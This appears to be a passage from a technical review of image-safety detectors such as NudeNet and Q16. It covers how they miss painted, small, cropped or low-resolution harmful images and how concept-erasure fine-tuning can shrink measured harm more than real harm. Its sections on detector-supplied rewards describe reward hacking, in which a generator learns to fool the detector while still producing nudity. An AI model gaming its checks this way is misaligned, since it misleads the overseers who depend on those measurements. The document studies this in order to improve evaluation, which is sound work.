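Artists and exhibitors often complain of the opposite problem, that detectors flag harmless nudes. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested this with three classifiers: NudeNet's old whole-image classifier, OpenNSFW2 (based on a model from Yahoo) and Private Detector (from the dating app Bumble). They ran each classifier on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 works tagged as nudes on WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The table gives the share of each set that each classifier flagged.

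| Images | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Riccio and colleagues count all artistic nudity as safe, so they treat every flag in the first two rows as a false positive. This makes the false-positive rates on the censored art very high.

A researcher checking whether a generator still produces nudes would treat NudeNet's flags on the WikiArt nudes as correct detections. If a painted nude counts as nudity, NudeNet's recall on these images was 8.0%. It missed 92% of them, compared with about 4% of the pornographic images. That gap is far larger than any the oil-painting test could have measured reliably, and it comes from thousands of images rather than 17.

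Style can't explain all of the gap, because pornography is also more explicit than most museum paintings. The censored artworks offer weak evidence that style matters. About two-thirds of them are photographs or photorealistic drawings, and NudeNet flagged them more than four times as often as the WikiArt nudes. But these works may also be more explicit, since platforms had already censored them. The fairest comparison would match photographs and paintings by pose and amount of exposed skin, which Riccio and colleagues didn't set out to do.

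The results also show that a detector's recall on photographs is a poor guide to how it treats paintings. NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 caught nearly the same share of the pornographic photographs, but OpenNSFW2 flagged more than four times as many of the WikiArt nudes. Two papers could therefore report very different flag rates for the same generated paintings if one used NudeNet and the other used OpenNSFW2.

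These results, like those of Qu and colleagues, apply to NudeNet's old whole-image classifier. The current detector could do better or worse on art, and finding out would require running it on labelled paintings.

### How a detector can make both errors

The same detector can both flag harmless art and miss harmful art. Its score may depend largely on how much an image resembles the pornography it was trained on, rather than on how harmful the image is. A realistic oil painting of an artist's model could then score high, while a much more explicit drawing in flat colours scores low.

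For example, suppose 1,000 paintings all contain nudity, but only 200 of them are pornographic. If a detector flags 30% of the pornographic paintings and 8% of the rest, it flags 60 pornographic paintings and 64 harmless ones. It misses 140 pornographic paintings, and more than half of its flags are false alarms.

The art study offers hints that realism raises the score. NudeNet flagged 8% to 13% of nudes from periods before 1900, but only 4% to 5% of those from 1950 to 2000, when many painters had moved away from realistic bodies. All three classifiers agreed in flagging 11 of the 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, whose nudes are fairly naturalistic, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, whose figures are elongated and simplified. Riccio and colleagues picked out Serebriakova because she had the most flagged works, which exaggerates the contrast. They conclude only that some styles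 attract more flags than others, and the link to realism is a guess. Subject matter also plays a part, since NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones.

Attempts to stop detectors from flagging art may make them worse at finding harmful art. Riccio and colleagues trained the three classifiers further, using WikiArt nudes as safe examples and pornography from Reddit as unsafe ones. All three then correctly classified more than 95% of other images from these sources. However, they passed only about 60% of the censored contemporary art as safe, a large fall for Private Detector and almost no change for NudeNet. The classifiers had probably learned to tell paintings from photographs, which would work very well on WikiArt and Reddit but not on contemporary art that consists mostly of photographs and photorealistic drawings. A detector that had learned this shortcut would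 also pass a pornographic painting, but the study had no set of pornographic paintings or drawings on which to test this.

Riccio and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. They used CLIP to compare each image with phrases describing pornography and phrases describing artistic nudity, then classified it by the closest matches. This passed 84.7% of the censored art and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, a big improvement, but it also passed 17.2% of the pornography, compared with 4.2% for NudeNet. The pornographic images it passed mostly showed women in refined poses and careful lighting, and none showed sexual intercourse. An artistic look seems to have been enough for some of them to be classified as art.

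### Whether artistic nudity counts as harm

Measuring recall on paintings requires deciding which ones are harmful, and researchers disagree about this. Qu and colleagues judge an image by its content and intention, whatever its style, though they call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in artistic form. Riccio and colleagues treat artistic nudity as safe, but admit that the line between art and pornography is blurred and that any rule for drawing it is too simple.

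Riccio and colleagues distinguish artistic nudity from pornography partly by intention, quoting a dictionary definition of pornography as meant to arouse erotic rather than aesthetic feelings. They add that typical pornography is formulaic and treats people as objects, while typical artistic nudity is original and presents them as subjects. Some scholars argue that nothing can be both art and pornography, while others point to artists who deliberately mix the two. Riccio and colleagues also stress the harm that mistakes do to artists, who increasingly depend on social media to show their work and can lose income when a platform removes it.

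These are good reasons for a platform to leave a painter's work alone, but they apply less clearly to generated images. There may be no artistic intent behind a generated image, especially when the prompt didn't ask for nudity. The reasons also depend on everyone involved having agreed to the work. Riccio and colleagues explicitly exclude intimate images made or shared without consent, which they say need separate research. A generated oil painting of a real, recognisable person in the nude could harm that person however tasteful it looked.

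An explicit anime picture would probably count as harmful under both positions, because Riccio and colleagues defend artistic nudity, not drawn pornography. The positions differ on ordinary painted nudes. The sexual category in *UnsafeBench*, taken from OpenAI's policy, includes nudity itself as well as sexual acts and other content meant to arouse. Even a non-sexual life drawing therefore fits its wording, but Riccio and colleagues would call it safe.

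For concept erasure, whether an image is harmful matters less. If a paper claims that a generator no longer produces nudity, every recognisable nude is a failure, even a harmless one in the style of a Renaissance painting. If the claim is that the generator no longer produces harmful sexual content, the same painting might not count as a failure. A paper that switches between these claims can make a detector's misses look correct, for example by promising to remove nudity and then defending unflagged painted nudes as art.

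The same choice arises with violence, although researchers discuss it less. A painting of a medieval battle may show as many wounds as a news photograph, and a detector that passes it has either missed violence or correctly passed a harmless historical scene. The "artistic violence" in the clusters that Qu and colleagues found includes similar fighting scenes, and someone with a more permissive standard would count fewer of them as misses.

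### Art styles in I2P

The effect of all this on a published number depends on how many of the harmful images in the test are stylised. If *s* is that share, a detector's overall recall is

recall = (1 − *s*) × recall on photographic images + *s* × recall on stylised images.

If a detector catches 60% of harmful photographic images and 20% of harmful stylised ones, its overall recall is 52% when 20% of the harmful images are stylised and 36% when 60% are. Safety fine-tuning can change the stylised share, so a recall figure measured on the original generator may not apply to the modified one.

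A first step for I2P would be to count the prompts that name an artist or an art style, a number that none of the studies above reports. The share may be substantial, though this is only a guess, because the prompts came from Lexica, the gallery that also supplied the generated images in *UnsafeBench*, where artistic images were often among the misses. The prompts are public, so a researcher could search all 4,703 for artists' names and words such as "painting" or "anime" in an afternoon.

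Such a count would give only a rough estimate of *s*. Some of the named artists may be photographers, and a generator can produce a painting-like image without being asked for one or ignore a request for a style. Sorting a random sample of the generated images by eye into photographic and stylised would give a more useful figure, but would have to be repeated for each generator.

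## Testing the detectors on small, cropped, partly hidden and low-resolution content

A detector can miss a harmful image, even an ordinary photograph, because the harmful part is small, blurred, behind something else or outside the frame. There is less evidence about these conditions than about painted styles. Qu and colleagues ran a controlled test of multi-panel images, and a few papers mention small or low-quality content in passing. No published test seems to measure how well NudeNet or Q16 detects cropped or partly hidden content, so any weakness there has to be inferred from how the detectors work.

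### How resizing removes detail

Detectors usually scale an image to a fixed input size before the neural network processes it. If that size is smaller than the original, fine detail is lost.

Suppose an image is 1,024 pixels wide and high, and everything harmful in it fits inside a square region 60 pixels across. NudeNet's default model takes images of 320 by 320 pixels, so the region shrinks to

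60 × 320 / 1,024 ≈ 19 pixels.

The region shrinks from 3,600 pixels in the original to about 350, a loss of roughly 90%. The table shows the same calculation for other detectors.

| Detector | Input size (pixels) | Width of the region (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet version 2 detector | 800 on the shorter side | 47 |
| NudeNet 3.4.2, larger model | 640 | 38 |
| NudeNet 3.4.2, default model | 320 | 19 |
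| Q16 with CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 13 |

The default NudeNet model uses YOLOv8, which makes predictions on grids laid over the image. The finest grid has cells 8 pixels wide, so a 19-pixel region spans just over two cells in each direction. ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP that Kil and colleagues use for Q16, divides a 224-pixel image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the region would fill roughly one patch. Detection is still possible at these sizes, but a person looking at the original image sees ten to twenty times as many pixels.

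The region's share of the frame matters more than its size in the original image. A region 30 pixels across in a 512-pixel image also ends up at 19 pixels. Generating larger images therefore doesn't help a detector find small content, as long as the original is at least as large as the detector's input.

notAI-tech's example code for the 640-pixel model sets the input resolution separately from the model file, so a paper should report both. Roboflow's *YOLOv8*, a documentation page from a company that hosts vision models, lists the standard version of NudeNet's small network at 640 pixels, which means four times as many pixels as NudeNet's default. notAI-tech gives no reason for the smaller size, but speed is a likely one, since it describes NudeNet as lightweight and offers a demo that runs inside the user's web browser.

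Published evaluations also differ in how much they resize images. Konovalova and colleagues generate the images for their nudity tests at 512 by 512 pixels, which the default model would shrink and the larger one would enlarge. Xue and colleagues, also in 2026, use the older version 2 detector, which scales the shorter side to 800 pixels unless that would push the longer side past 1,333. Third-party code on Hugging Face follows the same rule. The older NudeNet can therefore process many more pixels than the current one, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because its network and training data also differ. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* uses version 2 for some benchmarks and version 3.4 for others, so its input size probably varies too.

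### Small in the frame

*Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) reports that NudeNet missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of nude images, often where the image quality was low or the body parts were small.

Finding small body parts in the images that NudeNet misses doesn't establish that size caused the misses, because small parts may be just as common in the images it catches. A better test would group human-labelled images by how much of the frame the largest visible body part takes up, then compute recall for each group. No such breakdown seems to exist for NudeNet.

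In the sample output in notAI-tech's documentation, the two smallest boxes, at 10 by 20 and 14 by 24 pixels, have the two lowest confidence scores. The other four boxes measure at least 20 by 37 pixels. A confidence threshold of 0.75 would drop only the two smallest. This is a single image, and the small boxes mark different body parts from the large ones, so the example only illustrates how a strict threshold could make the detector miss small content.

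Size can't explain every miss. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* reports a manual review in which NudeNet's overall accuracy was at most 73.33%, even though the researchers had picked images that were easy to recognise. NudeNet missed individual body parts about half as often in the generated images as in the real ones. Size may explain this difference, because the generated images had simpler content, which probably means fewer and larger figures. But simple pictures may also have plainer backgrounds and more standard poses, which could explain it too.

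Researchers could test the effect of input size by running both current NudeNet models on the same labelled images. If the larger model caught many more of the small cases but about the same number of large ones, its larger input size would be the likely cause. An improvement on all kinds of images would be weaker evidence for this, because the larger model is also a bigger network.

### Several panels in one image

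Text-to-image generators sometimes produce a grid of small pictures instead of a single scene. Qu and colleagues noticed such grids among the images the detectors missed, commonly with four or nine pictures. To test the effect of this layout, they made each of the 17 photographs from their oil-painting test into 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 grids, apparently from smaller copies of the photograph.

The share of correct predictions generally fell as the number of panels in the grid grew. This result has the same weaknesses as the one for paintings, including the tiny sample. But accidental changes to the content are a much less likely explanation for the fall here, because making a grid doesn't require a generator to redraw the photograph.

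If the grids do repeat one photograph, the harmful share of the image stays about the same, so the fall must come from the smaller panels or the unfamiliar layout. At the 224-pixel input of a detector based on CLIP ViT-L/14, a panel is 112 pixels wide in a 2 by 2 grid, about 75 in a 3 by 3 grid and 56 in a 4 by 4 grid. Qu and colleagues emphasise layout, which they consider a particular problem for detectors trained on real-world images. Their test can't separate the effects of layout and panel size, and both may contribute.

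The layout in this test may matter less to the current NudeNet than to the old whole-image classifier, because an object detector is designed to find many objects in one image. Size would still matter, since in a 4 by 4 grid 320 pixels wide, each panel is 80 pixels wide, and a body part that takes up a fifth of the panel's width is 16 pixels across.

Grids are probably the easiest of these conditions to correct for. A researcher can cut each grid into its panels, run the detector on every panel at full size, and count the grid as harmful if the detector flags any of them. This causes more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless panels and its errors are independent, it will flag about 9% of harmless nine-panel grids.

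### Blurred and low-resolution images

Some images lack detail from the start, such as the FLUX.1 Dev images that Xue and colleagues generate at only 256 by 256 pixels. NudeNet enlarges them to 800 pixels. A region that fills the same share of the frame as in the earlier example is 15 pixels across in such an image and 47 after enlargement. Enlarging adds no detail, so the detector receives a smooth, blurry region of a kind that may be rare in its training data. Q16 loses much less because it would reduce the image to 224 pixels anyway.

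Differences in image size complicate comparisons between generators. The paper gives the image size for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as 512 by 512 in one place and 256 by 256 in another. If the larger size is right, resolution may explain some of the difference in flag rates on I2P, which are 24.74% for FLUX.1 Dev and 45.71% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Comparisons between safety methods on the same generator are less affected, since the image size should be the same for all of them.

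The effect of low resolution on a detector's flag rate is hard to predict, because blur can cause false alarms as well as misses, as it did in *VisualErase*.

*UnsafeBench* can't settle this question because its annotators excluded images they couldn't judge, such as very blurry ones. This removed 29% of the images from Lexica and 13% of those from LAION-5B. Excluding images that nobody can interpret, including those that have degraded into noise, is reasonable because they contain no recognisable harm for a detector to miss. But the annotators may also have excluded some images whose content a patient viewer could just make out. If so, the benchmark's scores slightly overstate how well the detectors perform.

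Qu and colleagues tested the effect of random noise. They drew three samples of 500 images that each detector had classified correctly and added very faint noise. Q16 and NudeNet's old classifier still classified at least 99.9% of them correctly. This suggests that tiny accidental changes rarely affect their results, but the noise was too weak for the test to show much about visibly degraded images.

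The closest measurement of the effect of low resolution comes from *GenImage* (2023), a benchmark for a different task, telling AI-generated images from real ones. The researchers trained several classifiers on ordinary images and tested them on degraded ones. All the classifiers did well at 112 by 112 pixels but worse at 64 by 64. JPEG compression also made most of them less accurate. CNNSpot held up against both compression and blur, which the paper attributes to the compressed and blurred images in its training data.

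These pixel sizes probably don't apply to NudeNet or Q16. Detecting a generated image can depend on faint traces that disappear quickly when the image is shrunk, whereas a body or a weapon often stays recognisable at quite low resolution. The benefit of training on degraded images is more likely to carry over, so if blur is a serious problem for safety detectors, adding blurred and compressed examples to their training data would be a sensible first step.

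### Cropped and partly hidden content

Cropping or covering part of a picture can hide the features a detector uses, even when a person can still understand what the picture shows. A viewer may know from two people's posture, expressions and surroundings that a picture shows sex, even if bedding covers their bodies or the frame ends at their shoulders.

NudeNet's labels cover only faces and body parts. It has no label for an act, a scene, or a bare back or thigh, so when no listed part is exposed and in view, even a flawless NudeNet would return nothing that counts as nudity. It might report a covered part, but the usual scoring rules ignore those labels.

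This puts a ceiling on recall. Let *v* be the share of harmful images in which at least one counted part is visible, and *r* the share of those images that NudeNet flags. Leaving aside the images it flags for the wrong reason,

recall = *v* × *r*.

Suppose raters find sexual content in 200 images, and a counted part is visible in 140 of them, so *v* is 70%. If NudeNet flags 98 of the 140, *r* is also 70% and recall is 49%. A better network or a larger input size could raise *r*, but recall couldn't pass 70% unless the researchers counted more parts or used another kind of detector. Counting bellies and armpits, for example, would raise *v* but also cause more false alarms.

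When a body part is only half hidden, NudeNet still has something to detect. It would probably assign a lower confidence score, so whether the image is flagged would depend on the threshold. This is plausible but hasn't been measured. *VisualErase* also lists covered people among NudeNet's false alarms, so covering doesn't always lead to a miss.

Other nudity detectors may depend on different cues and so make different mistakes. Sanna and colleagues attribute NudeNet's correct results on their pictures of printed clothes to its recognising specific body parts. They guess that Magnet AI, a commercial forensic tool, instead measures the percentage of exposed skin. If they are right, Magnet AI could miss a mostly clothed person with one exposed part that NudeNet could detect, and could flag a large bare back that NudeNet could ignore. However, they didn't set out to test how covering the body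 affects detection.

### How whole-image classifiers differ

A whole-image classifier can respond to a combination of posture, setting and objects, so it should cope better than a detector that looks for particular parts when the most explicit part of a scene is out of view. For instance, a picture of a raised weapon and a cowering person suggests violence even if no wound is visible. However, no test seems to have compared the two kinds of detector on cropped versions of the same images.

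Small content in an otherwise harmless picture is likely to be harder for these classifiers to detect. Q16 represents all 256 patches of an image with one vector, and CLIP learned to match such vectors to captions, which usually describe the main subject. A detail that fills one patch may barely change the vector. Q16's original rule amounts to a threshold of 0.5, but Kil and colleagues use 0.7, which makes a weak signal even less likely to be flagged.

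Q16 may have missed the swastika tattoo in *UnsafeBench* because the tattoo was small, as tattoos often are in photographs of people. Its training photographs may also have included few such symbols, which would explain the miss equally well. But GPT-4V missed the tattoo too, and it had presumably learned what a swastika looks like. Lack of training is therefore a less convincing explanation, though one image isn't enough to tell which is right.

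Q16 may also lose content through its own cropping. CLIP's standard preprocessing scales the shorter side of an image to 224 pixels and keeps only the central square, which discards a third of a 3:2 image. Researchers can avoid this by padding wide or tall images to a square first, although this makes everything in them smaller.

Some commercial services classify actions separately from body parts. The documentation for Hive's *Visual Moderation* describes a classifier output for sexual activity, which includes kissing if at least one of the people is nude. A list of visible body parts can't express that rule, because it depends on what the people are doing. The documentation's description of what the output should cover is not evidence of its accuracy.

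For sexual content, the "Q16 or NudeNet" rule mostly fails to combine the strengths of a whole-image classifier and a part-by-part detector. If the body parts on NudeNet's list are out of view, NudeNet can't detect them, and Q16 wasn't trained to recognize sexual content. A whole-image classifier that was, such as LAION's NSFW detector, would complement NudeNet better on these images, though it would add its own false alarms.

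## How fine-tuning can lower the measured rate more than the recognisable harm

A detector such as NudeNet catches some kinds of harmful image much more often than others. After safety fine-tuning, the share of a generator's images that it flags can therefore fall either because the generator makes fewer harmful images or because more of its harmful images are of kinds the detector tends to miss. Only one published study seems to have used both detectors and human reviewers to count nude images before and after concept erasure. Its results suggest that most of the measured fall is real, but that the share of nudity that remains can be two to four times what NudeNet's figures imply.

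### Adding up the flagged images

Let *n*₁ be the number of harmful images of one kind and *r*₁ the detector's recall for that kind, with *n*₂ and *r*₂ for the next kind, and so on. Leaving false alarms aside,

flagged images = *n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂ + …

Training can lower this sum by reducing the number of harmful images or by shifting them to kinds for which the detector has low recall. In the invented example below, a generator makes 1,000 images before safety fine-tuning and 1,000 afterwards.

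| Kind of harmful image | Recall | Harmful before | Flagged before | Harmful after | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic | 0.8 | 360 | 288 | 80 | 64 |
| Stylised | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 240 | 72 |
| Total | | 400 | 300 | 320 | 136 |

Measured harm falls by 55%, from 300 to 136, but recognisable harm falls by only 20%, from 400 to 320. The detector's recall on each kind of image is unchanged, but its overall recall drops from 75% to 42.5% because most of the harmful images are now stylised.

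If the tuning had removed 20% of each kind, the detector would have flagged 240 images. So 60 of the 164 flags that disappeared reflect less harm, and the other 104 reflect the change in mix. In general,

flagged after / flagged before = (harmful after / harmful before) × (recall after / recall before).

Here that is 0.8 × 0.567 = 0.453. The measured fall is too large whenever overall recall drops. Judging by the 136 flags alone, there could be anywhere from 170 harmful images, if all were photographic, to 453, if all were stylised, so harm could even have risen.

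False alarms partly hide the effect. If the detector also flagged 5% of the harmless images, it would flag 330 images before fine-tuning and 170 after, a fall of 48% instead of 55%. When almost no harm is left, false alarms can outnumber the correct flags, as probably happened in *VisualErase*.

The kinds in this sum could also be large and small figures, or more and less explicit ones. Explicitness complicates the comparison, because a generator that moves from fully explicit pictures to partly covered figures produces images that NudeNet catches less often but that are also less harmful. A count of images labelled only as nude or not nude doesn't capture that improvement.

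### When the detector supplies the reward

A detector can shape a generator by supplying a reward during training, by labelling or filtering the training data, or by scoring the checkpoints or methods that researchers choose between. The reward creates the most direct pressure towards harmful images that the detector misses.

*Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut et al., 2026) uses the Falconsai classifier in this way to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce an image. Falconsai gives the finished image a probability *p* of being "nsfw", and the reward is 1 − *p*. A second network, the critic, predicts this reward from the half-finished image. Training makes a step more likely if the final reward exceeds the critic's prediction, and less likely if it falls short.

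In an invented example, Falconsai scores a photographic nude 0.90, a painted nude 0.20 and a clothed person 0.02. The rewards are 0.10, 0.80 and 0.98. If the critic first predicts 0.10, the painted nude beats the prediction by 0.70 and the clothed person by 0.88, so training reinforces both almost equally. Once the critic predicts 0.80, only the clothed person beats the prediction, by 0.18. Training would still favour clothed people, but more slowly. If Falconsai also scored the painted nude 0.02, training would never favour the painted nude or the clothed person over the other.

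The critic can't correct such a mistake, since it learns to predict Falconsai's score rather than what a person would see. The training prompts do cover drawn content, because Vysotskyi and colleagues made them by captioning images from a set that includes drawings and pornographic anime. How much this helps depends on Falconsai's recall on such images, which they don't report.

They warn that a poor detector could lead to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving the intended goal. Their example is a generator that learns to fool the detector while still producing the concept. They suggest using rewards from several detectors, or human evaluation, as extra protection. Their paper includes neither for nudity, so it is unknown whether any reward hacking occurred.

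A related system leaves the generator's weights alone, so it isn't fine-tuning. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a small controller that intervenes every few steps while a frozen generator works. At each intervention it chooses how strongly to subtract an unsafe direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detectors' verdict is a weighted average,

score = 0.4 × NudeNet + 0.6 × OpenAI's moderation API,

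and an image counts as unsafe if its score exceeds 0.5.

With these weights, NudeNet can contribute at most 0.4 to the combined score if both detectors give scores between 0 and 1. A nude that it detects with complete confidence would therefore still count as safe if the moderation score was below about 0.17. Han and Lee name the moderation endpoint as "text-moderation-latest", which sounds like a model for text rather than images. Unless the name is a mistake, it is unclear what more than half of the combined score measured.

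The controller's final reward rises with a score for visual appeal and with the CLIP similarity between the image and its prompt, and falls with the detectors' score. The similarity term helps preserve the user's request, but for a harmful prompt, it combines with the detector term to favour an image that still shows the requested content while getting a low detector score. Strong interventions also incur penalties, so the controller may do best by stopping as soon as the detectors' score is low, even if a person would still recognise the content.

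The controller, however, has far less freedom than a fine-tuned generator. It can only adjust the strength of a correction whose direction the method has already fixed, so it probably can't learn an entirely new style that the detectors miss. Exploiting blind spots seems a bigger risk in Vysotskyi and colleagues' system, which changes the generator itself.

Fine-tuning without a trained safety classifier can have the same problem. *SafeDiffusion-R1* rewards a generator using HPSv2, a CLIP-style model. The method averages the vectors of some safe descriptions, subtracts the average for some unsafe ones, and scales the result to length one to get a safety direction *v*. If the prompt's vector *z* points away from *v*, the method replaces it with *z* + *αv*, rescaled to length one, where *α* sets the strength. The reward is the similarity between the resulting prompt vector and the image's vector.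 Changing the prompt's vector avoids rewarding the generator for following an unsafe prompt, but if HPSv2 gives a harmful drawing and a harmless one nearly the same vector, both still get nearly the same reward.

### When the detector labels the training data

A detector's misses do less damage when it is used for labelling than when it provides the reward, because the generator isn't rewarded for producing the missed images. But training may not make those images any less common.

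*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* uses NudeNet to choose its training images. For each update, it generates images from 20 random starting points, scores them with NudeNet, and keeps the four with the highest scores. An existing erasure method, such as ESD, then uses those four to train the generator away from nudity. A nude that NudeNet misses is unlikely to be among the four, so it has little influence on the update.

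If training removed the 300 flagged images in the invented example above but left the other 100, measured harm would fall by 100% and recognisable harm by 75%. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because a generator that learns to avoid the nudes NudeNet catches should also avoid many similar ones that NudeNet misses. Training with a reward could make the gap larger, because the generator could learn to produce painted nudes instead of photographic ones without producing fewer nudes overall.

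The paper also tests a deliberately weakened NudeNet. With ESD as the underlying method and the weakest signal, a separate detector found nudity in 308 of 4,000 images, compared with 201 for the intact signal and 510 for ESD alone. So the method tolerates an unreliable detector fairly well. However, the weakening was random, and random errors tend to average out over many updates. If NudeNet consistently misses small or painted figures, the training signal will leave them out.

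*VisualErase* builds its nudity training set from 109 pairs of images, each showing the same person nude and clothed. NudeNet's boxes determine where an inpainting model adds the clothes, and the researchers keep only pairs in which this removed the nudity. If NudeNet finds nothing in an image, the inpainting model has no area to cover, so the image presumably can't enter the set. NudeNet's misses therefore narrow the range of examples but don't teach the generator that nudes are acceptable.

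Han and Lee also use detectors as labellers. Running the detectors on every half-finished image would be slow, so they train a small network, called a probe, to predict the detectors' score. They admit that the probe inherits the detectors' biases and gaps. When they tested it on images that the controller was steering, its miss rate rose from 4% to 6%, so steering made the probe slightly less accurate. But the test treated the original detectors' scores as correct, so it can't reveal harm that those detectors missed.

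### When the detector is the yardstick

Even if a detector plays no part in training, using it to choose between checkpoints can favour those whose harmful images it misses. Suppose one checkpoint produces 300 harmful images, of which the detector catches 40%, and another produces 200, of which it catches 70%. The detector flags 120 from the first and 140 from the second, so a researcher who chooses the lower flag rate picks the more harmful checkpoint. The more checkpoints the researcher compares, the more likely it is that the lowest flag rate is partly due to low recall.

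For years, researchers have compared erasure methods by their NudeNet results. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced ESD, reports the percentage change in nudity detections on I2P relative to Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) still counts an image as nude if NudeNet gives any exposed body part a score above 0.45. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes NudeNet-based evaluation as widely adopted, but notes possible biases and false positives and adds a second judge. If methods that score well are more likely to be published and reused, the field may slowly select for methods that lower NudeNet's recall as well as methods that reduce harm.

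This pressure is probably much weaker than a reward. A researcher might compare a few dozen checkpoints, whereas Han and Lee train each controller for 20,000 episodes. But this kind of selection is easy to overlook. To choose how often the controller intervenes, Han and Lee compared flag rates on their test prompts, using the same detectors that supplied the reward. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the flag rate was 0.21 with an intervention every five steps and 0.34 with one every six, so they chose five. That is sensible if the detectors are right, but it means they later measured the system on prompts that had helped to select it.

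### What a held-out detector can show

A held-out detector is one that researchers use to evaluate a generator but not to train or select it. It protects well against a generator that has learned a quirk of the training detector, because it may not share that quirk.

Vysotskyi and colleagues trained with Falconsai and evaluated with NudeNet. Total detections on I2P fell 95%, from 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 40 for their generator. The comparison isn't exact, because the two generators started from slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion. Without the labels for bellies, armpits and feet, detections still fall 93%, from 362 to 26. This fall could be mostly false only if the generator produced harmful images that two quite different detectors both missed.

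Han and Lee use Q16 to rule out circularity, since it was never part of their reward. The table gives the flag rates for ordinary I2P prompts without and with the controller.

| Generator | Training detectors | Q16 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.41 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 → 0.19 | 0.44 → 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 0.44 → 0.23 | 0.45 → 0.22 |

The rate falls by 48% to 55% when measured with the training detectors and by 51% to 59% when measured with Q16. If the controller had mainly exploited errors specific to the training detectors, the fall measured with Q16 should have been smaller.

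The paper also gives flag rates for the unmodified generator and five other safety methods, on ordinary and adversarial prompts. In all 24 pairs of figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, the Q16 rate is exactly 0.02 higher. Only the controller's own results do not follow this pattern. Han and Lee attribute the small differences to Q16's different decision boundary and coverage, but such different detectors would normally disagree by varying amounts. Someone should repeat the check before relying on it.

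Even a flawless check with a held-out detector can mislead if both detectors tend to miss the same kind of image. In the invented example, a held-out detector with a recall of 0.7 on photographic images and 0.25 on stylised ones would flag 262 images before the tuning and 116 after, a fall of 56%. This seems to confirm the original detector's 55% fall, although harm fell by only 20%. Another held-out detector, with a recall of 0.6 on both kinds, would flag 240 and then 192. It is worse than the original detector at finding photographic harm, but it measures the 20% fall correctly because its recall doesn't depend on the kind of image.

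Q16's recall is unlikely to be as even, because both Q16 and NudeNet's old classifier tended to do worse in the oil-painting test. If fine-tuning shifted harmful content into painted styles, both sets of results could therefore omit it.

Q16 is an especially weak check for nudity because it wasn't trained to recognise sexual content. It is more useful for violence, but Han and Lee don't report Q16's results by category, so the most informative figures, those for violence, aren't available.

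They describe Q16 as structurally independent of the training detectors. Its design is, but two networks with different designs can still miss the same drawings if both learned mostly from photographs. A better test of independence would run the detectors on harmful images labelled by people and count how many of one detector's misses the other catches.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* uses a more suitable pair of detectors for nudity. It trains with NudeNet and evaluates with OpenNSFW2, a whole-image classifier built for sexual content, explicitly to avoid circular results. The two detectors don't miss all the same images, as the WikiArt nudes showed. OpenNSFW2 isn't strictly held out, because the researchers also used its counts when deciding how many starting points to score and keep. They didn't just pick the setting with the lowest count, so this probably made little difference.

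### Human ratings before and after erasure

The same paper allows a more direct test because it reports counts from NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 and human annotators for the original generator and nine modified ones. Each detector scored 4,000 images per generator, and people rated 2,000. The table shows the counts as percentages. The last column divides NudeNet's rate by the human rate, which roughly estimates NudeNet's overall recall if false alarms are rare. "Guided" marks methods that also used NudeNet to select training images.

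| Generator | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | People | NudeNet ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% | 0.75 |
| UCE | 17.2% | 33.5% | 49.7% | 0.35 |
| EAP | 9.9% | 28.6% | 37.0% | 0.27 |
| RECELER | 6.3% | 17.3% | 33.0% | 0.19 |
| ACE | 5.7% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 0.23 |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.8% | 24.0% | 0.22 |
| EAP, guided | 6.9% | 16.0% | 18.6% | 0.37 |
| RECELER, guided | 2.6% | 8.2% | 21.8% | 0.12 |
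| ACE, guided | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.38 |
| ESD, guided | 2.3% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 0.85 |

For the five unguided methods, the ratio drops from 0.75 to between 0.19 and 0.35. ESD reduces nudity by 92% according to NudeNet but by 73% according to people. OpenNSFW2 measures an 85% reduction, so a second detector corrects only part of the discrepancy. UCE reduces nudity by 75% according to NudeNet and by 45% according to people.

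This is the best available evidence that a detector's overall recall can fall after erasure. The paper concludes that the human ratings closely match the automated results. The order of the methods is broadly the same in both, but the reductions differ in size.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that people and detectors didn't score the same set of images. The detectors scored images from 200 prompts and people scored images from 100, and those 100 prompts may have been harder to make safe. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If people rated half of the images that NudeNet scored, and that half included every ESD image NudeNet flagged, NudeNet would still have flagged at most 212 of the 480 nudes, or 44%. For RECELER, the equivalent limit is 38%.

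People may also have used a broader definition of nudity, and the paper gives no detailed criteria. If erasure tends to leave partly covered or indistinct figures, people may still call them nude while NudeNet's scores fall below its threshold. Some of the gap would then come from images becoming milder, which is a real improvement that isn't reflected in the human count. Kil and colleagues similarly note that detectors and VLM judges can disagree because they have different thresholds for severity.

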